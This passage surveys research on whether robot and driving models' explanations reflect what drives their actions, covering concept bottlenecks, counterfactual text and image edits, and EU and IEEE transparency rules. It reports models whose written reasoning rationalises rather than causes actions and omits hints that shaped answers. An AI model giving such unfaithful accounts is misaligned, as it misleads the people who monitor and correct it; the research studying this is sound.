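*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) reports that people more readily accept that a saliency map fits an object when the map extends past the object's edges than when it misses part of the object. A designer could therefore make the same explanation more convincing by adjusting the map's colours.

Maps are still useful to engineers, who can compare hundreds of them and check a suspicion by editing images. But the study gives little reason to expect that a coloured overlay would help someone standing in a kitchen with a jar.

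### Networks that reason through named concepts

A map marks a place in the image and leaves the viewer to work out what matters about it. Another approach is to build the network so that its reasons have names from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the calculation in two. One part, $g$, predicts a set of concepts that people have chosen in advance, and the other, $f$, draws the conclusion from those alone:

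$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

For a knee x-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the conclusion is how severe the arthritis is. For the jar, the concepts might be "coarse grains", "metal lid" and "label reads salt".

This makes a counterfactual test easy. A doctor can switch off "bone spur" and see whether the model still predicts severe arthritis. If the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur, switching it off also corrects the mistake. When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted concepts with a radiologist's values, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. They made the corrections automatically, so nobody had to notice the mistakes.

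The model loses little accuracy by using concepts. On x-rays it did at least as well as an ordinary network, and on 200 bird species its best version was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The bigger drawback is that someone has to label the concepts in the training images. A household robot would need concepts for every object it might confuse with another.

Concept names can also mislead. Concept scores are usually decimals, and during training they can pick up information unrelated to their names, a problem known as leakage. A score of 0.62 for "coarse grains" might partly reflect the lid. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that such a score no longer represents the probability that the concept is present, so the robot could not accurately report it as one. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini,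 Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) develops separate measures for leakage about the final conclusion and leakage between concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to round each score to yes or no before the second part of the model uses it.

Real users have benefited less than the simulations suggested. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which people used a model's advice: 12 dermatology specialists and trainees to diagnose skin conditions, and 104 other people to play blackjack. Seeing the model's concepts led people to agree with it more often but did not make them significantly more accurate, and some of their trust was misplaced. Of the 52 blackjack players who could change the concepts, only 23 did.

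In a larger study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested 705 people on spotting fraudulent emails or telling two species of sparrow apart. With emails, people were right 76% of the time unaided, 81% when they saw the model's answer and 83% when they also saw its concepts, but the last two figures did not differ significantly. When the model was wrong, however, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. Across both tasks, concepts helped most when people found the task hard, could easily recognise the concepts and changed them. "Is there a paper label on the jar?" would be a much easier concept to recognise than "Are the grains coarse?"

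### Concepts inside vision-language models

Many newer robots use vision-language models, and researchers can look for concepts inside these after training, as with the probes that recovered facts about bowls and plates from OpenVLA's hidden states. Koh and colleagues had already found limits to this approach in ordinary image networks, where their probes got 9% of bird features wrong, compared with 3% for a network trained on the concepts. Even a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. *STAGE* later found a gap in a robot model between what probes could recover and what the model used.

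Recent work therefore builds the concepts into the model. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds an editable layer of named concepts to a model that handles images and text. Raising the scores of concepts that were truly present in each photo increased accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1% on everyday images and from 76.5% to 83.2% on birds. On birds, however, it also changed about 10% of the predictions that had been right, which suggests the scores don't perfectly match the concepts they are named after.

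*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of concepts with an ordinary caption, and a text classifier chooses the label from the caption alone. Adding one feature typical of the correct class to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes the model most often got wrong. The added feature came from the class, not the photo, so the result shows that the label depends on the caption but not that the caption describes the image accurately.

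This design is attractive for a robot that talks because the reason for its answer is already a sentence. If the caption were "a glass jar of coarse white grains", the user could change "coarse" to "fine" and see whether the answer changed from "sugar" to "salt", but they still wouldn't know why the captioning model had written "coarse".

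## Whether the robot's stated reasons drive what it does

In a caption bottleneck model, the caption is bound to affect the label. Robots that write a sentence before they move usually lack this guarantee, because their network computes the movement from both the sentence and the camera image. During training, the network may learn to use the image and ignore the sentence.

Suppose the kitchen robot runs on a network like this. It writes, "The jar on the left contains sugar, so I will pick it up," and its hand moves to the left. The sentence came before the movement but may not have caused it. The hand might have gone left whatever the network had written, for instance because the sugar was on the left in most of its training recordings.

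Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness (whether it reflects what produced the conclusion or action) from its plausibility (how convincing people find it). An explanation that is plausible but not faithful is a rationalisation, and they warn that this may be the worst combination. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the reason given with it is what produced the prediction.

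In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out four requirements for the text a model writes before its answer. Reversing a step should change the result; otherwise, the step was irrelevant. The result should depend on the written reasoning, not on an unstated factor. The text should include all the critical causes, though not every calculation. The reasoning should also be sound, but they apply this requirement less strictly, because a faithful account of a model's reasoning has to include any bad reasoning. If someone changed "left" to "right" in the kitchen robot's sentence and the hand still went left, the sentence would fail the first requirement.

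### True, useful and faithful

The text a robot generates can describe the scene accurately, improve the robot's performance, or reflect what caused its action, and each of these can be true without the others.

Text can be faithful and still false, as with the jar of salt. "I picked this up because it contains sugar" is wrong about the jar, but it may be the robot's actual reason for picking it up. Barez and colleagues describe a car whose text is unfaithful. Its vision system registers a cyclist but classifies them as a static sign, and its text reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who trusted that text would look for the fault in the wrong place. Text that mentioned a sign would also have been false, but it would have led them to the classifier.

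Learning to write out its reasoning can also improve a robot's performance when that text doesn't produce its actions. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, studied robots that write out a plan, the positions of objects and the next movement before they act. In one version, the researchers left this text out of some training examples so that the robot could later act without writing anything. On 90 simulated tasks, these robots succeeded 89.4% of the time without writing anything, compared with 90.8% for robots that wrote the text, and ran about three times as fast. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to write the text improved the network's internal representation of the scene, which then helped it choose movements.

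A larger project reached a similar result. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot model that learned from written reasoning about nearly a million recorded robot runs. The finished model writes no reasoning when it moves, but it succeeded on 86.9% of a set of simulated tasks, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without the reasoning.

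Writing text may help the robot more in varied settings. Chen and colleagues found that the robot did better on real-robot tasks when it wrote the text at run time, and more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle when it didn't. This suggests that the text sometimes guides the movement, but a higher success rate can't show that a particular sentence led to a particular movement.

A driving model can explain a scene correctly and then plan a path that doesn't follow from its explanation. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained models to write an analysis of a driving scene and then plan a path, using camera images and text that gave the car's speed, recent positions and route. The researchers then mirrored the recent positions, so that a car that had been drifting left appeared to have been drifting right, but didn't change the images. In every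 output they inspected from one model, the analysis was still correct, but the planned path followed the false positions. For example, the model gave reasons for a left turn and then planned a path to the right.

### Why people can't judge faithfulness by reading

Before VLAs existed, *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state, from rationalisations, which justify its behaviour afterwards. Kim and colleagues thought rationalisations could help people accept self-driving cars but would be less useful for helping them predict what a car would do or communicate with it.

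The system had two networks. A controller predicted the car's acceleration and change of course from dashboard video, using an attention map that gave some regions of the image more weight than others. A second network generated sentences such as "The car slows down because the light is red." This second network had two introspective versions. One used the controller's attention map directly, and the other had its own map but was trained to keep it close to the controller's. A third version, which produced rationalisations, could attend to any part of the image, regardless of the controller's map.

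In one scene where the controller attended to the vehicle in front, the introspective versions produced explanations such as "because the car in front is moving slowly". The rationalising version missed that vehicle and produced "because it's turning to the right".

Human judges accepted all three kinds of explanation at similar rates. Across 250 stretches of video, they accepted 64.0% of the rationalisations, 62.4% of the explanations that used the controller's map and 66.0% of those that used the similar map, a gap of only nine explanations between the highest and lowest.

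Such ratings can't show whether an explanation is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who could judge that would already have to know how the model worked and would not need the explanation. Judges can only rate plausibility, or how well the explanation fits what they see. The sentences that Kim and colleagues used for training were also rationalisations, because they came from people watching videos of other people's driving. A shared attention map shows only that the controller and the explanation writer used the same part of the image. The controller might have responded to the vehicle's brake lights while the writer responded to its size.

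Measuring whether an explanation helps people make better decisions doesn't solve the problem either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. The highlighting would help them but reveal nothing about how the system reached its answers.

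Experiments in which robots' explanations helped people fix failures are evidence that the explanations were useful. To learn whether the explanations were also faithful, meaning that the stated reasons drove what the robot did, a researcher has to test the robot itself.

### Changing the text and measuring the path

The most direct way to test whether text drives an action is to change only the text and see whether the action changes. Song and colleagues replaced the decision in a model's text with an incompatible one from another scene. The model's score on a standard driving benchmark went from 92.6 to 92.4.

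The benchmark may have been too easy for that result to be as damning as it looks. A model trained without images or written reasoning scored 92.9, while one that had both but lacked the text about speed, history and route scored 54.6. If a car can score well by continuing its recent motion, training does little to make it use the images or its written reasoning. A score can also stay the same when the path changes, as long as both paths are acceptable.

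Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (October 2026) measured the change in the path instead, in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They tested four driving VLAs as their developers had released them: AutoVLA, ORION, and two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo. For each scene, they recorded the model's text and planned path. They then edited the text, fed it back in with the same images and motion history, and had the model plan again.

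A model may react to any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. Manalu and colleagues therefore also gave the model a paraphrase of its text and subtracted the effect:

$$\Delta_T(s) = D\big(a_T(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big) - D\big(a_{\text{para}}(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the scene, $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path planned from the model's own text, $a_T$ is the path after the edit, and $a_{\text{para}}$ is the path after the paraphrase. $D$ is the average distance between matching points on two paths. If changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" moves the path by 0.8 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2 metres, the effect of the change in meaning is 0.6 metres.

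For Alpamayo-1.5, the newer Alpamayo model, rewriting the text to contradict the model's stated decision moved the path by an average of 0.639 metres. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, so rewriting the decision had about 19% as much effect (0.639 / 3.28 ≈ 0.19). The table compares this with the other models, giving each percentage as a share of that model's own response to blank cameras.

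| Model and set of scenes | Effect of rewriting the decision | Effect of deleting the text | Change with cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.196 m (8%) | 0.450 m (19%) | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.261 m (10%) | 0.667 m (26%) | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | −0.018 m (none) | 0.178 m (7%) | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.483 m (15%) | 0.219 m (7%) | 3.24 m |
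| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.639 m (19%) | 0.005 m (0%) | 3.28 m |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing the decision in it. For ORION, changing the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing the text. These two models seem to need some text in the usual place, but its content makes little difference to the path.

Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning more consistently than Alpamayo-R1. On Alpamayo-1.5, two other edits, negating the decision and swapping in one from another scene, had 14% to 18% of the effect of blank cameras, compared with only 2% to 3% on Alpamayo-R1. According to Manalu and colleagues, the two versions share an architecture, but the newer one had an extra stage of reinforcement learning. This suggests that training can strengthen the link between text and action.

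But when the researchers deleted Alpamayo-1.5's text, the path moved hardly any further than when they paraphrased it. The model apparently drives much the same without its text, though the wrong text can disrupt its driving. So even if changing the text can change an action, the text may not have produced that action on an ordinary trip.

The 19% does not mean that the text accounts for a fifth of the decision, because the model can't see the road without its cameras. Changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" might move the car only a metre or so, even if it followed its text perfectly. It would be fairer to compare the effect of changing the text with how far the path moves when the scene itself calls for the other decision. Even by that standard, ORION's result would be hard to reconcile with the idea that its stated decision guides the car.

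### Whether the car goes where its text points

Manalu and colleagues also ran a simpler check that required no editing. For scenes in which a model's text committed it to going left or right, they looked at which side its path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes (93%). Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in 71 of 155 (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), which is about what chance would produce.

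Together with the editing test, these figures show that text can predict an action without causing it. AutoVLA's text nearly always gave the correct direction, yet rewriting its decision barely changed the path. One likely reason is that the text and the path both depend on the driving instruction AutoVLA receives as part of its input. An instruction to turn left could lead it to write "left" and, separately, to plan a left turn. A passenger could rely on the text to know which way the car was about to turn, but an engineer probably couldn't change the turn by correcting the text.

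Alpamayo-1.5 is more puzzling, because its text had the most influence on its path but did not predict its direction. Some of the edits changed the stated speed as well as or instead of the direction, so the text may affect speed more than steering. The check may also be unfair to this model. Its text often describes a small nudge around an obstacle, and on a road that bends left, a car that nudges right will still end up to the left of where it started. On the same 202 scenes, the median endpoints of the "left" and "right" paths were 0.01 metres apart for Alpamayo-1.5 and 7.06 metres apart for AutoVLA, which suggests that many of AutoVLA's paths were real turns.

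### Taking the reason out of the picture

A second kind of counterfactual test changes the scene instead of the text. Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to remove physical objects named as the reason in a model's text, such as a stopped truck, from every camera view. They chose software that also removed shadows and reflections, because the glow of tail lights could have revealed that a car had been there. They then reran three of the models to generate new text and a new path. The test covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

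The new text never cited the removed object, which is encouraging for anyone worried about hallucination. It shows that the models' mentions of trucks depended at least partly on a truck being present.

But the path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. With the object removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right. The planned path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of this failure but no rate, so it is unclear how common it is.

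When the truck disappeared from the scene, so did the stated reason. This showed only that the image affected the text, and a separate comparison is needed to find out whether the reason affected the path. A researcher who looked only at the text would have wrongly concluded that the explanation was faithful, because a faithful explanation would have changed in the same way.

The kitchen robot could fail in the same way. Suppose it writes, "I'm taking the left jar because its label reads 'sugar'." A researcher then erases the label from the image, and the robot writes, "I'm taking the left jar because it contains white grains," but makes exactly the same movement. The label affected the robot's explanation but wasn't necessary for the movement.

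### Five checks and a trained critic

Editing text and images for every scene is slow, which makes it hard to train a model to be faithful in this way. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (July 2026), Foutter, Cercola and colleagues look for a faster substitute. They call reasoning "functional" if it improves performance and "faithful" if it reflects how the model chose its action. They compared Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after a round of reinforcement learning. The planned paths often improved even when the reasoning text stayed the same or got worse, so better driving did not show that the reasoning had improved.

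Their own driving model writes three things before it plans a path $a$. These are a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification ($z_2$) and a choice of manoeuvre ($z_3$), such as "lane keeping". Foutter and colleagues first define a causal form of faithfulness, which they call mechanistic. If someone overwrites step $k$ with $z_k'$, the model's $K$ steps and its path should satisfy

$$p\big(a \mid do(z_k = z_k'),\, o,\, z_{<k}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{z_{k+1:K}\,\sim\, p(\cdot \mid z_k')}\big[\,p(a \mid z_K)\,\big]$$

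The left side is the probability of a path after the change, given the observation $o$ and the earlier steps. The right side averages over the later steps that could follow the new one, and uses only the last of these to predict the path. The observation is not an input to that prediction, so the camera may influence the path only through the text. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car should plan a right turn, whatever the image shows.

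Taken literally, this definition is stricter than anyone should want. A car that planned its path from the words "turn right" alone would have no information about where the road went. A sensible car would get the decision from its reasoning and the exact curve from its cameras, so it would fail the definition. Barez and colleagues' version is more practical because it requires an explanation to identify only the important causes and how they relate. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that perfect faithfulness will probably never exist, so researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs.

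Foutter and colleagues can't easily train a model on the causal definition, so they use a behavioural one that needs only the model's output. It consists of five checks, each of which asks whether one part of the output is consistent with an earlier part or with the image. Each check $R(u, v)$ is 1 if part $v$ is consistent with part $u$ and 0 if it is not. The overall result for an output $\tau$ is the product over the set of checks $\mathcal{C}$:

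$$\mathcal{F}(\tau) = \prod_{(u,v)\,\in\,\mathcal{C}} R(u,v)$$

An output that passes four checks and fails one gets 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, so it counts as inconsistent.

To apply the checks during training, the researchers built a critic called Pinocchio. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label 40,000 examples, some with deliberately inserted inconsistencies, and trained a smaller vision-language model to reproduce the labels. On a sample of 100 examples, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators about 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. The researchers then rewarded the driving model both for accurate paths and for text that passed the critic's checks. The table compares this model with one rewarded only for accurate paths. Both were trained on scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

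| Check | Rewarded for the path alone | Also rewarded by the critic |
|---|---|---|
| The description matches the image | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| The justification follows from the description | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| The manoeuvre fits the justification | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| The path carries out the manoeuvre | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| The path fits the justification | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| All five | 43.4% | 61.4% |

The improvement came with a small loss of accuracy, as the average error in the path rose from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. Gemini labelled the critic's training data and also graded these results, so some of the gain may only reflect the driving model learning what Gemini accepts. A rival method, which rewarded text for matching expert reasoning, reached 57.5%.

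The researchers also tested whether the model would respond to rare dangers. They used an image generator to add hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist to 66 scenes, then counted the scenes in which the text and the path both responded to the hazard and the path fitted the stated reason. Their model did this in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6%, or about five scenes against three, which is far too few to establish which model is better. Both scores are very low, but none of the models had trained on generated images, so they may do better with real hazards.

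The model's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of the scenes, but its text did so in only 18.2%. So in at least some scenes, the car reacted appropriately to a danger that its text did not give as a reason.

### Why consistent text can still be a rationalisation

Foutter and colleagues describe passing all five checks as necessary but not sufficient for causal faithfulness. If the text produced the path one step at a time, each step should fit the one before, so an inconsistency suggests that something else influenced the path. But a model can write consistent text and still compute the path in some other way. The kitchen robot would pass every check if it correctly described a sugar jar on the left, gave the user's request as its reason for reaching left, and reached left, even if its hand always went left.

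AutoVLA's results suggest that a robot's stated reasons can match its actions without driving them. The model's text and path agreed on direction 93% of the time, although its stated decision had little influence on the path. Training on consistency could make rationalisations harder to detect, because a model can become consistent either by making its path follow its text or by learning to write text that suits the path it was going to plan anyway. An engineer would have to edit the text and see whether the path changes to find out which had happened.

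A robot's text can arguably be faithful without passing the checks, because the first check tests whether the text is true. If the kitchen robot mistakes salt for sugar, writes "sugar" and picks up the jar for that reason, its text faithfully reports its mistaken reason but would fail the check against the image. Foutter and colleagues' argument works only if a faithful model also perceives the scene and reasons about it correctly.

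Other researchers also mix the two properties. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use "behavioral faithfulness" for how well the steps in a model's reasoning agree with a video. This is worth measuring, and they found that models with better-grounded steps performed better on unfamiliar material. But a developer who reads that a robot's model is "faithful" in this sense still doesn't know what drives its actions, only that its statements tend to match what it saw.

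### Leaving something out

Some tests of stated reasoning may be too harsh. A common test for language models adds a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C". If the hint changes the model's answer but the model doesn't mention it in its written reasoning, the reasoning counts as unfaithful. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These models date from early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

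Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, since a few sentences can't include everything that happens inside a network. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When they allowed models more computation, the share that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions it. They conclude that leaving out one reason doesn't prove an explanation unfaithful, but they don't claim that all such explanations are faithful.

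This matters for robots because users want short answers. If the kitchen robot says it chose the left jar because of its label, but leaves out that the jar was also slightly closer, the answer is incomplete but may still be faithful. The objection does not apply to the driving models, though, because Manalu and colleagues changed the decision stated in the text rather than penalising omissions. In some models, the path hardly moved after this change.

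### When a report is good enough

A robot can therefore report the scene correctly without explaining why it acted. When the driving models stopped mentioning a truck that was no longer there, their reports improved, but the car's path sometimes showed that the reason they now gave was not what moved the car. People can check what a robot says it saw by looking at the scene, but looking at the scene and the action isn't enough to check its reason for acting, because a rationalisation can fit both.

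Researchers often overlook the difference between a model's stated reasons and what drives its behavior. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 about models that write out their reasoning. It classified about 22% of them, and 14 of the 37 on autonomous systems, as relying on that text as an account of how the model worked.

One reply is that a model's stated reasons are useful even if they aren't faithful. Barez and colleagues partly agree, and recommend that people continue to use them for communication and monitoring. They point out that some failures do more harm than others. A model that invents reasons for an answer it took from a hint misleads the reader, while one that leaves out a shortcut it used may give an account that is incomplete but not false.

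Whether the reply holds for a robot depends on what the listener does with the text.

| What someone uses the text for | What has to hold | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| To learn what is in the scene | The text is true of the scene | Compare it with the scene or the camera image |
| To know what the robot is about to do | The action usually matches the text | Count the matches over many runs |
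| To predict what the robot would do in a different scene | The stated reason affects the action | Remove or change the stated reason in the image and see whether the action changes |
| To change what the robot does by correcting its text | The text affects the action | Rewrite the text and compare the result with a paraphrase |

The reply is strong for the first two uses. If a robot says there is a second jar behind the cereal, the user benefits whether or not that sentence affected how it moved its hand. If a car nearly always turns left after announcing a left turn, its passengers can prepare. In both cases, the developer should measure how often the statements are right, and the robot should present them as reports of what it sees or is about to do.

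A robot's stated reason can mislead people who rely on it in new situations, even when it correctly describes what is in front of the robot. Suppose a delivery robot stops in a corridor and says, "I stopped because I saw a person." There is a person in the corridor, so the building's manager concludes that the robot stops for people and lets it run during visiting hours. But if the robot actually stopped because of a dark patch on the floor, it might not stop for the next person. The manager could have checked this by having someone stand on a lighter part of the floor while the robot moved slowly and someone kept a hand on the stop button.

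Older modular robots have an advantage because the planner works from facts that an engineer can read and change. To check whether the kitchen robot's planner chose jar_1 because its record gave the label "sugar", an engineer can change the label to "salt", run the planner again and see whether it chooses another jar. Jacovi and Goldberg would still require this test, since they regard the claim that a system is interpretable by design as unproven until someone checks it.

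## What standards and laws require

An engineer who can edit a robot's records can find out whether its label for a jar affected its plan. Users, regulators and accident investigators usually have to rely on what the manufacturer has built into the robot and agreed to share. Standards and laws set some minimum requirements for what manufacturers build in and share. The most relevant are IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from an international association of engineers, and two European Union laws, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act.

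### IEEE 7001

The IEEE standard treats transparency as a property an assessor can test. *IEEE P7001* (2021), which describes the draft, defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and in a form the stakeholder can understand. Since it can come from the designers, a good manual counts towards a robot's transparency even if the robot can't speak. IEEE (2022) published the final version that March.

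The draft divides stakeholders into five groups with different needs.

| Group | What they need |
|---|---|
| Users | To understand what the system is doing and why, and to predict what it will do |
| The public and bystanders | To know that they are dealing with a machine and what data it records about them |
| Safety certifiers | Evidence of how the manufacturer tested the system and, at higher levels, its source code and details of its training data |
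| Accident investigators | A record of the events before an accident and, ideally, of the system's internal decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | The investigators' findings, and evidence of how the company manages quality and ethical risks |

Each group has its own scale, from 0 for no transparency to 5, so a robot that keeps detailed records but can't answer questions could score high for investigators and low for users. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes levels 1 to 5 as ranging from minimally acceptable to stringent.

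A robot can reach the lowest level for users through documentation alone, without answering questions. A higher level requires it to answer "Why did you do that?", and a still higher one requires it to answer hypothetical questions such as "What would you do if I fell down?" This order fits the survey by Wachowiak and colleagues, in which people cared more about potential problems than about the reasons for ordinary actions.

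The draft's examples for users concern what a robot does, not what it sees. The question "What did you see?" fits the definition of transparency if the answer helps explain an action, such as the kitchen robot handing over salt that it mistook for sugar. It is less clear whether the definition covers questions about a jar that the robot noticed and ignored.

The drafting group deliberately set some requirements beyond what well-designed systems could do at the time, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers can ignore the standard unless a law or contract requires them to follow it.

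### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is binding and comes closer to requiring robots to explain themselves. It replaces a 2006 directive and, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), applies from 20 January 2027.

The key passage, Annex III, section 1.1.6, covers machinery that operates with some autonomy and has "self-evolving behaviour or logic". Where relevant, such machinery must respond to people appropriately, for example through words or gestures. It must also give its operators an understandable account of the actions it plans, for example by stating the next action and the reason for it.

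A robot could meet this requirement without telling people what it has perceived. "I'm going to hand you this jar because you asked for sugar" states a planned action and a reason, but doesn't reveal that the robot has misread the jar. The requirement also applies before the robot acts, so it doesn't oblige the robot to explain afterwards why it brought salt. And it protects operators, a group that would not normally include passers-by.

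The passage appears under "ergonomics", along with rules on posture and work rate, and its general aim is to reduce discomfort, fatigue and stress. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that a screen or a light communicates the robot's plan well enough. The meaning of "self-evolving" is also debatable. A robot that keeps learning after its sale clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether the term covers one whose network stopped learning at the factory.

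Other parts of Annex III also allow alternatives to speech. Before a machine starts, its operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent the machine from starting while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning signal. A care robot that cannot move its hoist while someone is underneath might comply without describing anything.

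If software performs a safety function in a machine of this kind, Section 1.2.1 requires the machine to be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. The only stated purpose of the data is to show a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine complies with Annex III. The section gives an injured worker no right to see the data, and it would not cover the choice between two jars.

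A separate log must show which versions of the safety software have been uploaded since the machine went on sale, and must stay available for five years. This could matter a great deal for a counterfactual test, because an engineer who reruns an image on a newer version of a classifier may get a different answer from the one the robot acted on.

The kitchen robot itself may fall outside the Regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use that already come under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. The Regulation also excludes motor vehicles.

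### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is more detailed but applies directly to few robots. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems, generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which Article 12 lists specific data to record. A robot's provider would have to decide whether to log rejected detections or the score of the second most likely label.

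Article 13 requires that deployers receive enough information to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and describe known circumstances that could create risks. A hospital that deploys a robot might learn from them that it often misses people in dim light, but the Article doesn't require the robot to warn a patient when the light is too dim.

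Article 14, on human oversight, says that the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They should also be aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems. A robot that described its detections could help with all of these. The Act does not prescribe a method, though, and mentions interpretation tools only as an example. Nguyen and colleagues' results with importance maps suggest that such a tool may not be enough.

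Article 86 gives people a narrow right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and law enforcement. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A warehouse worker might be able to use this right if an employer dismissed them because of performance data from robots' cameras, but it would not cover someone who salted their coffee because a robot mistook salt for sugar.

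The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements and removed most machinery from their direct scope. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones on logging, information and human oversight. The table shows how the rules are likely to apply to several kinds of robot.

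| Robot | Main rules for its AI | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Factory robot whose vision system stops it when it detects a person | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with AI requirements added by 2 August 2028 |
| Surgical robot | EU law on medical devices and, if its AI is high-risk, the AI Act | 2 August 2028 for the AI Act's requirements |
| Robot whose data an employer uses to evaluate staff | AI Act, for that use | 2 December 2027 |
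| Self-driving car | EU vehicle law, with the AI Act applying only indirectly | Depends on the vehicle rules |
| Domestic vacuum cleaner | General product safety law, and the AI Act only in limited cases | Already in force, apart from the AI Act's high-risk requirements |

The provisions that the Commission must carry over to machinery do not include Article 86. This makes little difference in practice, because that article never covered AI that is high-risk only as part of a machine.

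The 2026 regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI counts as one if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only provides convenience or assists the user does not perform a safety function. So "there is a person ahead" would probably count as safety-related, while "the jar contains sugar" probably would not, even if both conclusions came from the same camera. A care robot that reads medicine labels is a harder case, because reading them assists the user but a mistake could poison someone.

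### Recorders for accident investigators

Investigators need answers after an accident, when the robot may be damaged and the people involved may be hurt or unsure what happened. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that all robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The paper calls the recorder "ethical" to express the view that using robots without one would be irresponsible, not because the recorder makes ethical decisions.

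*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard. The robot sends the recorder time-stamped data on its sensors, motors and decisions, and the recorder sends nothing back. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest, so how far back the record goes depends on the size of the memory. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) gives 17 to 25 hours as typical for a flight recorder and as little as 30 seconds for a car's. With 30 seconds of memory, the kitchen robot would probably have overwritten its record of the jar before anyone tasted the coffee.

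The draft has one optional field for camera frames and another for a decision and its reason. Apart from labels and time stamps, a record of the robot's operation needs only the robot's clock time and a checksum, a number that helps detect corrupted data. The draft has no standard field for detected objects, their labels or scores. Manufacturers could put these in a field they define themselves, but investigators would then have to work out each manufacturer's format.

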